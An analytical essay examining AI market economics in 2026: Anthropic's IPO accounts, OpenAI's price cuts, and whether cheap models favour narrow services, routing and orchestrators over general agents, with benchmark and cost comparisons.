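Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October 2026, when it applied to list its shares. Most of the figures below come from Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. The second-quarter profit and the profit margin used here to calculate that quarter's revenue come from *OpenAI，新模型价格砍半* (2026), by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经.

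| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.4 billion | −$3.0 billion |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | −$8.1 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | −$0.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 alone | About $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge caused by a rise in the company's value. The operating figures are a better guide to its business.

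Two other revenue figures come from outside the half-year accounts. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's annualised run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, at $47 billion in May. The second-quarter accounts support this, since four quarters at that level would total about $46 billion. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss*, Anthropic told prospective investors that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, a figure Business Insider reported separately from the filing.

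OpenAI has filed its IPO paperwork only confidentially, so it has no public accounts to compare with Anthropic's. 第一财经 repeats an unattributed market report that OpenAI could use up $278 billion in cash between 2026 and 2030. Comparing the two companies' revenue also requires care because they count cloud sales differently. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when a customer buys $1 of tokens through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of about 20 cents.

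Anthropic's results are hard to reconcile with a disruption that has already happened. The company earned its first-half revenue in the same months that the four developers' share of OpenRouter's tokens collapsed. But the results do not rule out an early stage of disruption, when an incumbent's sales to demanding customers grow fast enough to hide its loss of other customers.

### OpenAI's price cuts

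OpenAI sells its models in tiers. In the GPT-5.6 family, Sol was the most capable, Terra the middle model and Luna the cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes Luna as a model for cost-sensitive, high-volume work, the kind that incumbents are expected to abandon when they are disrupted from below. On 30 July 2026, three weeks after launching the family, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%.

More price cuts followed over the next three months. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) gave a promotional price for Sol until at least 21 November. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reported new versions at half their predecessors' prices or less. The table shows prices in dollars per million tokens. For a new model, the earlier price is that of its predecessor in the same tier.

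| Date in 2026 | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 → $0.20 | $6.00 → $1.20 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 → $2.00 | $15.00 → $12.00 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 → $4.00 | $30.00 → $20.00 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 → $0.10 | $1.20 → $0.50 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $4.00 → $2.00 | $20.00 → $10.00 |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | $2.00 → $1.00 | $12.00 → $5.00 |

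GPT-6 Luna's input price is less than half what the average open model cost in summer 2025, so its developer has not retreated from cheap work.

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the July price cuts to greater efficiency. Sol had helped engineers rewrite the software that runs the models, which lowered serving costs by 20%, and its experiments made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If those gains were separate and applied fully to Luna, they would reduce its cost by about 30%. The rest of Luna's 80% price cut must have come from other savings or a smaller profit on each token. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to another motive, pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their higher prices.

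The August cut applied to Sol, then OpenAI's flagship. Since September, OpenAI has had a more expensive flagship, GPT-6 Astra, which costs $10 for input and $50 for output, the same as Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Forkast interprets this pricing as a way for both companies to protect their margins before going public. In early July, output from OpenAI's best GPT-5.6 model cost five times as much as output from the cheapest, but by late September, Astra's output cost 100 times as much as GPT-6 Luna's. OpenAI can therefore compete with DeepSeek for email sorting without offering the same discount to customers who need Astra.

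Anthropic comes closer to the retreat that the theory predicts. At the end of July, its mid-tier Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 for input and $15 for output, more than Terra cost even before its price cut, and NDTV's *OpenAI Cuts AI Model Prices By Up To 80%* placed Anthropic's models at the costlier end of the market. But Anthropic still sells its small Haiku models, and it had never depended on customers who want the lowest prices. OpenAI may also have aimed its cuts partly at Anthropic, since Franzen compares GPT-6 Sol's price to the Sonnet tier's.

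Google has always offered cheap models. Journal du Net found that it was among the five most used developers on OpenRouter in every month of the year to August 2026, and ranked first in four of those months. The Asia Business Daily says Google prioritises light, fast models such as Gemini Flash. Even in 2025, Nagle and Yue calculated that removing every open model would have raised total spending on OpenRouter by only 1% to 3.5%, partly because many users could have switched to cheap closed models such as Gemini Flash Lite.

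### When the cheap model takes the flagship's work

OpenAI's cheap models also compete with its expensive ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 84.36% on one benchmark at a cost of $33.27. Three months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 84.04% for $1.33, even before the July price cut. A customer who needed only that level of performance could have cut the bill by 96% and stayed with OpenAI.

OpenAI encourages this change, suggesting that a programming team use Sol to plan the work and Luna to carry it out. Suppose a job needs a million output tokens, a fifth of them for planning. At the prices of 30 July, the job would cost $30 with Sol throughout, or $6.96 with Sol for planning and Luna for the rest. OpenAI would then need more than four times as many such jobs to collect the same revenue, which is more growth than Lisk's estimate of price sensitivity would predict.

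This is cannibalisation, which Igami found had made disk-drive companies delay. OpenAI accepted it within weeks of launching the GPT-5.6 family. Whether the choice was sensible depends mainly on how many of the customers who moved to Luna would otherwise have followed Lindy to DeepSeek. Profit may fall by less than revenue, because running a job on Luna probably frees chips to serve customers of Sol or Astra.

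The price cuts had not won back traffic on OpenRouter by November, when Chinese models still held six of the top nine places. OpenRouter may miss much of the cuts' effect, though, because OpenAI has never ranked first there and Journal du Net suspects that OpenAI's customers mostly use its own API. DeepSeek, by contrast, raised the API prices of its latest flagship models in mid-August, according to an analyst quoted by Global Times. DeepSeek's traffic kept growing, so at least some of its customers were not there only for the lowest price.

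### Open models from American companies

American companies' open-weight models include OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and NVIDIA's Nemotron family. NVIDIA sometimes publishes Nemotron's training data too. Taboga likens these open-weight releases to Microsoft's support for Linux.

These releases had been little used on OpenRouter by late 2025. Over the 13 months that Aubakirova and colleagues studied, DeepSeek's open models processed 14.4 trillion tokens, OpenAI's 1.7 trillion and Google's 0.8 trillion. OpenAI's total is low partly because its open models came out only in August 2025.

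Releasing an open model is an odd way to compete for a company that sells access to closed ones. If a hosting company runs gpt-oss, OpenAI earns nothing from those requests, though the model may keep developers familiar with OpenAI's products and away from DeepSeek's. Google can earn money by hosting Gemma on its cloud service. NVIDIA has the most to gain because it sells chips to whoever runs the models, so it is not really defending a frontier developer's business.

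### Whether cheap customers are worth serving

The published accounts don't show what OpenAI or Anthropic earns from its cheapest models, but Anthropic's computing costs give some idea of its margins. It spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55 cents for every dollar of revenue. According to Sacra, a research firm, this rose from 48 cents in the second quarter to 58 cents in the third, mainly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. These figures include more than the cost of answering customers' queries, so they don't measure profit per token.

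Competition among hosting companies offers better evidence. Nagle and Yue found up to 19 companies serving the same open model, most of them at less than $1 per million tokens. Some hosts have other businesses, such as making AI chips, and some may be spending investors' money, so their low prices do not prove they are profitable. If they can cover their costs, a company as large as OpenAI probably can too, provided its cheap model is small enough. The profit on each request will be small, because any host can undercut a higher price.

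Whether low-paying customers are worth serving depends on whether a developer has spare chips. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and 30 cents an hour to run, and earns $6 an hour from demanding customers or $1 from low-paying ones. A developer with too few chips should use them all for demanding customers and leave the others to DeepSeek. A developer with idle chips that it has already committed to renting gains 70 cents an hour per chip by serving low-paying customers, even though $1 does not cover the full cost of $2.30. Anthropic's purchases of short-term capacity suggest that it had too few chips in the third quarter, which gives it a good reason to stay at the expensive end of the market.

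That could change quickly. Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments* reports that Anthropic has about $417 billion in minimum future payments, largely for computing equipment, data centres and cloud services, which is more than six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. But much of Anthropic's revenue depends on monthly usage, which customers can reduce without breaking a long contract. If demand from large customers grew more slowly than planned, Anthropic would have to pay for chips it could not keep busy with high-priced work. It would then have the same reason as OpenAI to cut prices and compete for customers like Lindy.

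## Whether cheap models favour narrow services over general agents

Lindy replaced Anthropic's model with DeepSeek-V4, which is cheaper but also general, and its assistants went on managing inboxes and calendars. For cheap AI to consist mainly of separate services built on narrow models, those models would have to outperform general ones at their own tasks by enough to justify the work of building them. Customers would also have to prefer a collection of such services to one agent that does everything.

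### Early contests with GPT-4

In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, on a mixture of financial and general text. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4 and with small models that other researchers had each trained for a single test. GPT-4 received only instructions and, on most tests, some worked examples. The table gives scores out of 100.

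| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial news | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Judging the tone of news and short posts towards a given subject | 88 | 75 | 87 |
| Sorting headlines about commodities | 86 | 82 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 57 | 61 | 83 |
| Working out how two named things are related | 47 | Not tested | 56 |
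| Answering a series of questions about a financial report | 76 | 43 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tests they shared, possibly because it was larger. The single-task models did much better than BloombergGPT and won three of the six tests. The best model at finding names used a conditional random field, a statistical method much older than language models. It scored 83 after training on agreements like those in the test, but only 17 after training on general text. GPT-4 scored 36 on the same test when given no examples.

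Later that year, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) reported a similar result in medicine. It introduced Medprompt, a way of getting better answers from GPT-4 without training it further. As *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) explains, the software first finds solved questions that resemble the new one and adds them to the instructions. GPT-4 then reasons through the question step by step several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the software combines the results.

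With Medprompt, a prompting method that uses no medical expertise, GPT-4 scored just over 90% on a test based on American medical licensing exams. It made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist system, which implies a previous record of about 86%. It also beat Google's specialist model Med-PaLM 2 with roughly a tenth as many model calls. Exam questions are, however, a limited guide to medical practice.

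Training on a whole field, such as finance or medicine, therefore did little to help a model compete with a stronger general model, while training on one exact task sometimes helped. Medprompt also suggests that a company can sell a narrow medical service without a medical model, because instructions and examples can partly replace training.

### Small models against GPT-5

Both small models and the general models they compete with have since improved. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tests which parts of an agent's work need a frontier model, using 30 tasks of increasing difficulty. The models worked on an invented database with eight simple tools, such as one for looking up a record and one for submitting a decision. The tasks didn't depend on live websites, and the models were very unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

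The study compared GPT-5 with 16 open-weight models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters. The best open-weight model was Google's Gemma 4 26B, a general model. The table gives the share of runs that each model completed correctly.

| Kind of task | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | 100% | 80% |
| Using one tool | 100% | 98% |
| Using two tools in sequence | 73% | 82% |
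| Choosing what to do next from an earlier result | 53% | 51% |
| Combining several sources that may conflict | 40% | 42% |
| Planning many steps under lasting constraints | 0% | 10% |
| All tasks | 60% | 60% |

Assuming that a Mac Studio costs 50 cents an hour to run, Karmakar and Chatterjee put Gemma's cost at 0.22 cents per completed task, against 3.27 cents for GPT-5. When Gemma ran on a rented data-centre chip, GPT-5 cost only about three times as much. A smaller model, Ministral 3 8B, completed 55% of the tasks on the Mac for about a tenth of a cent each.

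Gemma matched GPT-5 on the harder tasks, but both models completed only about half the tasks that involved a choice, and a company could not rely on either for long plans. Some of the differences in the table may be due to chance, since most of the figures come from 45 runs per model. The study also does not show how Gemma compared with the frontier models of May 2026, because GPT-5 was about nine months old by then.

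These results support small models more than specialised ones, because most of the models were generalists. FunctionGemma, which Google made for calling tools, scored lowest, but it was also the smallest, with 270 million parameters. Every model Karmakar and Chatterjee tried did worse when told to break a task into structured steps, which counts against dividing work into bounded parts. That was only one way of dividing the work, though, and well-designed software might do it better than an instruction can.

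A small tuned model can beat a much larger one if the task is narrow enough. *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that argues for small models, cites an 8-billion-parameter model trained to choose among more than 10,000 tools. The model beat a 402-billion-parameter model on ToolBench, a test built from over 16,000 real APIs. But choosing the right tool is only one step in an agent's work, and the result does not show that the small model could plan the rest.

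### How much a narrow model saves

*DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) describes a diagnostic system built around JSL Medical Small 7B, a medical model with 7 billion parameters. The model scored 88.2% on standard medical benchmarks, against 24% for general Llama models. The comparison is weak because guessing would score about 25% on questions with four options.

The paper also compares costs with two frontier developers' models. A case costs 0.72 cents with the DeepLens system, 1.10 cents with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.28 cents with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A hospital with 10,000 cases a year would save at most $56 by using DeepLens instead of either model, though the paper treats the difference as material.

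A narrow model pays for itself on cost alone only if it handles enough work:

tasks needed per year = yearly cost of building and maintaining the model ÷ saving per task

If tuning, testing and maintaining a narrow model costs $10,000 a year, the hospital would need about 1.8 million cases a year to break even at a saving of 0.56 cents per case. That $10,000 is a modest sum if it includes any of an engineer's time.

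Cheap general models raise that number. At the September 2026 prices of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, a task with 2,000 tokens of input and 200 of output would cost 0.03 cents. Even a narrow model that cost nothing to run would have to handle more than 33 million such tasks a year to recover the $10,000.

Falling prices therefore weaken the main financial reason for building narrow models, contrary to what many people expect. A narrow model may still be worth having if it is more accurate or faster, or if the customer cannot send data to an outside company. Those reasons will matter more to a bank or a hospital than to a startup that sorts email.

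Some narrow tasks do reach the necessary volume. *Exstill* gives the example of a guard, a model that checks each message to a chatbot and assigns it one of a fixed set of labels. A popular chatbot could easily receive 33 million messages. Narrow models may therefore do best inside large AI products, where customers don't choose them or even know they are there.

### Routing and orchestration

A company can use both cheap and frontier models. Routing software sends each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it. In orchestration, a controlling model plans the job, calls other models and tools one at a time, and chooses the next step after each result.

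The savings from routing depend on how accurately the router separates simple requests from difficult ones. Suppose that 80 of every 100 requests are simple, and that a cheap model costs 1 cent per request and a frontier model 20 cents. Sending all 100 requests to the frontier model costs $20.00. A perfect router cuts this to $4.80, but one that sends half the simple requests to the frontier model cuts it only to $12.40. A router that sends all the simple requests and five of the difficult ones to the cheap model cuts it to $3.85. If those five fail, and each failure costs the company more than 19 cents, the company loses more than the 95 cents it saved compared with the perfect router.

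*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) argues that companies used to choose a single best model and now choose a routing policy, a set of rules for matching tasks to models and levels of effort. However, the router in the paper's test was given the benchmark each question came from. A router in a real product has to identify the type of task from the request, so its savings would probably be smaller.

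The paper also notes that developers' budget models cost about a fifth as much per token as their flagships and match the previous quarter's flagship on most professional work. A company could therefore route all its tasks among one developer's models, as OpenAI suggests doing by planning with Sol and carrying out the work with Luna.

Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, built and tested an orchestrator, a model trained to direct other models and tools. Most of the team worked at NVIDIA, including Peter Belcak, who had argued for small models a few months earlier. They trained the orchestrator from Qwen3-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters. It could use web search, a program that runs code, specialist models for mathematics and coding, and large general models including GPT-5. In each of up to 50 turns, it reasoned about the problem, sent a request to one of these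 and received the reply.

Training used the same kind of reinforcement learning as DeepSeek's R1, with a reward for more than correct answers. Simplified, the reward for a correct attempt was:

reward = a × correctness + b × cheapness + c × speed + d × use of the tools the user prefers

A wrong attempt earned nothing, however cheap it was. Each measure was scaled from 0 to 1 relative to other attempts, and the weights reflected a particular user's preferences. For example, if a is 1, b is 0.5 and the other weights are 0, a correct attempt costing 5 cents earns 1.5, a correct attempt costing 25 cents earns 1.0 and a wrong attempt earns 0. The model therefore learns to prioritise correctness, then low cost.

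The next table compares the resulting model, Orchestrator-8B, with other arrangements. Humanity's Last Exam contains very difficult academic questions, FRAMES has factual questions that need several sources, and τ²-Bench has customer-service tasks that require tools. Cost and time are averages per question across the first two benchmarks.

| System | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost | Minutes |
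|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search and code tools | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2 cents | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 directing other models | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8 cents | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B directing other models, without the extra training | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 cents | 18.3 |
| Orchestrator-8B | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 cents | 8.2 |

Orchestrator-8B did slightly better than GPT-5 for less than a third of the cost. Its training clearly mattered, because the other models delegated badly. GPT-5 passed most of its work to the weaker GPT-5 mini, while the untrained Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5. Orchestrator-8B's lead on τ²-Bench is less certain, because Su and colleagues could not reproduce the 84.2% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.

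The small model still called a large model on about 40% of its steps in τ²-Bench, so it did not replace GPT-5. When Su and colleagues tried it with an unfamiliar set of models that did not include GPT-5, its score fell to 22.0% on Humanity's Last Exam and 48.8% on τ²-Bench, and its average cost rose to 34.8 cents. It still directed those models better than its rivals did, but GPT-5 working alone with basic tools would have scored higher and cost less.

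If a customer switched to an orchestrator like this, OpenAI would keep the customer but lose most of the revenue. The whole job cost about 70% less than with GPT-5 alone, and OpenAI would receive only part of that smaller amount.

### Composer 2

Composer 2, a model Cursor trained to run the agent built into its code editor, is specialised but large. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight general model from Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active.

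Cursor first trained the model further on text that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks in a close copy of its own product, with the same tools. A penalty discouraged long solutions, but each extra step added less to the penalty as a job went on. Training therefore favoured finishing easy requests quickly and continuing to work on hard ones.

The table gives some of Cursor's results. Most come from tests in Cursor's own software, but Opus 4.6's Terminal-Bench score comes from a public leaderboard.

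| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 75.8% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 59.1% | 74.8% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 76.8% | 66.5% |

On CursorBench, the extra training raised Kimi K2.5's score by 25 points. Composer 2 beat every model in Cursor's comparison except GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model tested. A general model therefore outscored the specialised one even on Cursor's own benchmark.

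Composer 2's advantage over Opus 4.6 also disappears on SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests whether models can fix reported problems in public code. Its improvement over Kimi K2.5 may be small on that test too. Moonshot AI reported that Kimi K2.5 scored 73.0% in Moonshot's own software, less than a point below Composer 2, and Cursor describes the two models' performance as similar.

Cursor argues that public tests are a poor guide to real programming. A typical CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines of code, against 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, and gives the model a much shorter description of the problem. The point is fair, but Cursor took the tasks from its own engineers' work and designed its model's training to resemble that work. CursorBench is also internal, so outsiders cannot easily check the scores.

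Composer 2.5's low price is the strongest evidence that customers benefit. 一色 (2026), editor of the Japanese technology site Deep Insider, reports that the model, released in May 2026, cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. This was a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.7 and about 86% less than Composer 1.5, which Cursor sold before it adopted Kimi K2.5. Cursor's additional training accounted for about 85% of the computing used to make Composer 2.5.

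Cheap open-weight models can therefore encourage specialisation by giving a company a strong model to start from. But the company then depends on that model's developer. Cursor did not at first disclose that Composer 2 was based on Kimi K2.5. After a developer found that model's name in the product's network traffic, one of Cursor's founders called the omission a mistake. In April, committees of the US House of Representatives wrote to Cursor's parent company about its use of Chinese models. Cursor, which now belongs to SpaceX, also offers the Grok models that it helped to develop, so it no longer relies on Composer alone to compete with frontier models.

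Composer 2 is also a poor example of a bounded component, because it works as an agent within its narrow field. It reads and edits files, runs commands, searches the web and may take hundreds of actions to finish one job.

### What the usage records show

Aubakirova and colleagues looked for signs of agent use in OpenRouter's records. Models trained to reason at length handled almost no traffic at the start of 2025 and more than half of all tokens by late that year. A growing share of tokens came from requests in which the model called a tool. The average input grew from about 1,500 tokens per request in early 2024 to more than 6,000, and the average answer grew from about 150 tokens to 400.

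The records analysed by Aubakirova and colleagues support the claim that agents have become common in programming, but not their conclusion that the median request is now part of an agent-like loop. They rely on average request lengths, which a few long requests can raise without changing the median. If nine requests have 1,000 tokens each and a tenth has 51,000, the average is 6,000 but the median is 1,000. Programming requests, which often exceed 20,000 tokens, account for most of the growth in average length, while requests for other kinds of work changed little. A long request might also be a single question about a long document rather than a step in an agent's loop.

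Among open-weight models on OpenRouter, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share to medium and large models during 2025. But companies often run small models on their own machines, where OpenRouter cannot count their use, so total use of small models may have grown.

If companies were assembling AI from many specialised parts, they would probably spread their work across several models. Demirer and colleagues found in Microsoft Azure's records that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. But most of those firms still concentrated more than 90% of their use in a single model in June 2025, and the researchers think they were mainly experimenting. A substantial minority gave a second model at least 15% of their use.

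Azure's records probably understate how much firms mix models. They covered mainly OpenAI's models at that time, so a firm that used GPT-4o through Azure and bought Claude elsewhere would appear to use only one model. The records also predate the rapid growth of Chinese models in 2026.

The earlier *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that people using the same app chose a mix of models. Users of the coding apps Cline and Roo Code favoured Claude 3.7 Sonnet but also made heavy use of Gemini 2.5 Pro and several others. This is compatible with the finding by Demirer and co-authors, who include Fradkin, because each user could stay with one model while the app as a whole uses several.

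Different models lead in different kinds of work. Demirer and colleagues found that use within a single category, such as translation, was far more concentrated than use across OpenRouter as a whole. Google's general models led in just over half of the 12 categories. Among the exceptions, programming best supports the case for specialists, because xAI's cheap coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, took the lead from Anthropic there in 2025. Its success is hard to interpret, however, because xAI offered it free for a time.

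The table shows what five companies use cheap open models for, with details from 一色 and, for Lindy, from NPR's earlier report.

| Company | Cheap model | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Qwen, among 13 models | Answering customer-service requests |
| DoorDash | Kimi K2.6, with Fable 5 for difficult cases | Reviewing code |
| Coinbase | GLM-5.2 or Kimi 2.7, as the default in an experiment | Whatever its internal systems send |
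| Lindy | DeepSeek-V4 | Running assistants for email and calendars |
| Cursor | Kimi K2.5, with further training | Running a coding agent |

Airbnb and DoorDash use cheap models as components of narrow services. Lindy and Cursor use them to run agents, and Coinbase uses them for general work. Coinbase's chief executive says the company's AI spending has almost halved while its token use is near a record. All the models in the table began as general models, and only Cursor is known to have specialised its model. These five well-publicised companies are not a representative sample, but they are evidence against the idea that cheap models naturally lead to one kind of product.

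### Whether agents outcompete tools

Competition might favour agents even if bounded services were cheaper, as the writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen was answering people who hoped that AI would remain a tool, giving information and advice while humans decided what to do.

Part of the argument is economic. A system that must wait for a person to approve each step is slower and more expensive than one that acts by itself, so companies that let AI act will beat those that do not. The other part is that an agent should become more intelligent, and better even at answering questions, because a system that learns to choose actions can also learn which data to collect, which calculations to run and when to stop thinking.

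ToolOrchestra is a small example of what Branwen described. Reinforcement learning taught an 8-billion-parameter model which computations to run and when, and it then outscored systems that followed a prompt. The growth of reasoning models and tool use on OpenRouter also fits Branwen's argument.

Branwen's argument has less force against Drexler's forecast, however, because Drexler counted agents with bounded tasks as services. A coding agent that takes 300 steps to fix a fault, delivers the result and stops would qualify, and an orchestrator that answers one question by calling six models would too. Much of the recent growth in agents could therefore count as growth in services.

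A more direct objection is that some jobs are hard to divide. If a flight changes while someone is planning a business trip, the hotel, the meetings and the budget may all have to change with it. Separate services for each would have to keep exchanging information, and any of them might miss a constraint that another had recorded. The longest tasks in AgentFloor were of this kind, and GPT-5 had its clearest advantage on them.

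Drexler's answer would be to have one service manage the plan and call on the others. This is reasonable, and Su and colleagues have shown that the planner can be a small model. But such a planner may come to act like a general agent, as Drexler predicted.

The disagreement can be tested if it is about what customers ask for. Customers are buying a service if they order a defined result and the system stops after delivering it, however many models or steps are involved. A general agent is a single system that customers give continuing authority over many kinds of work. Airbnb's customer service fits the first description, and Lindy's assistants come closer to the second.

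### The links from cheap models to services

The table applies this evidence, with the earlier evidence on buyers' needs, to the chain that leads from cheap models to AI services.

| Link | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models perform better than most buyers need | Holds for some work | Cheap models suffice for translation and simple tool use, but many programmers keep upgrading |
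| These buyers choose mainly on price and fit | Partly holds | Lindy and Coinbase chose this way, but many buyers pay more for closed models with similar scores |
| This favours modular systems with parts from different companies | Partly holds | DoorDash mixes suppliers, but a company can also route work among one developer's models |
| Narrow models are the cheapest adequate parts for most tasks | Fails so far | They win some exact tasks, but cheap general models leave little to save |
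| Customers buy mainly bounded services and have little use for general agents | Untested | Usage records identify the model and not the product |

The fifth link could still hold even though the fourth fails, because general models can power bounded services just as well. According to 一色, Harpreet Arora, who leads work on agent infrastructure at the hosting company Vercel, has seen customers begin to send tasks that do not need the best model to the cheapest one that is good enough. This change in which model customers use would look the same whether they had bought one assistant or 20 separate services.

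To test the fifth link, researchers would need to compare spending on products that do one defined job with spending on assistants that accept any request. Token counts don't separate the two, because one company may use a DeepSeek model to handle refunds while another uses the same model to run an office assistant.
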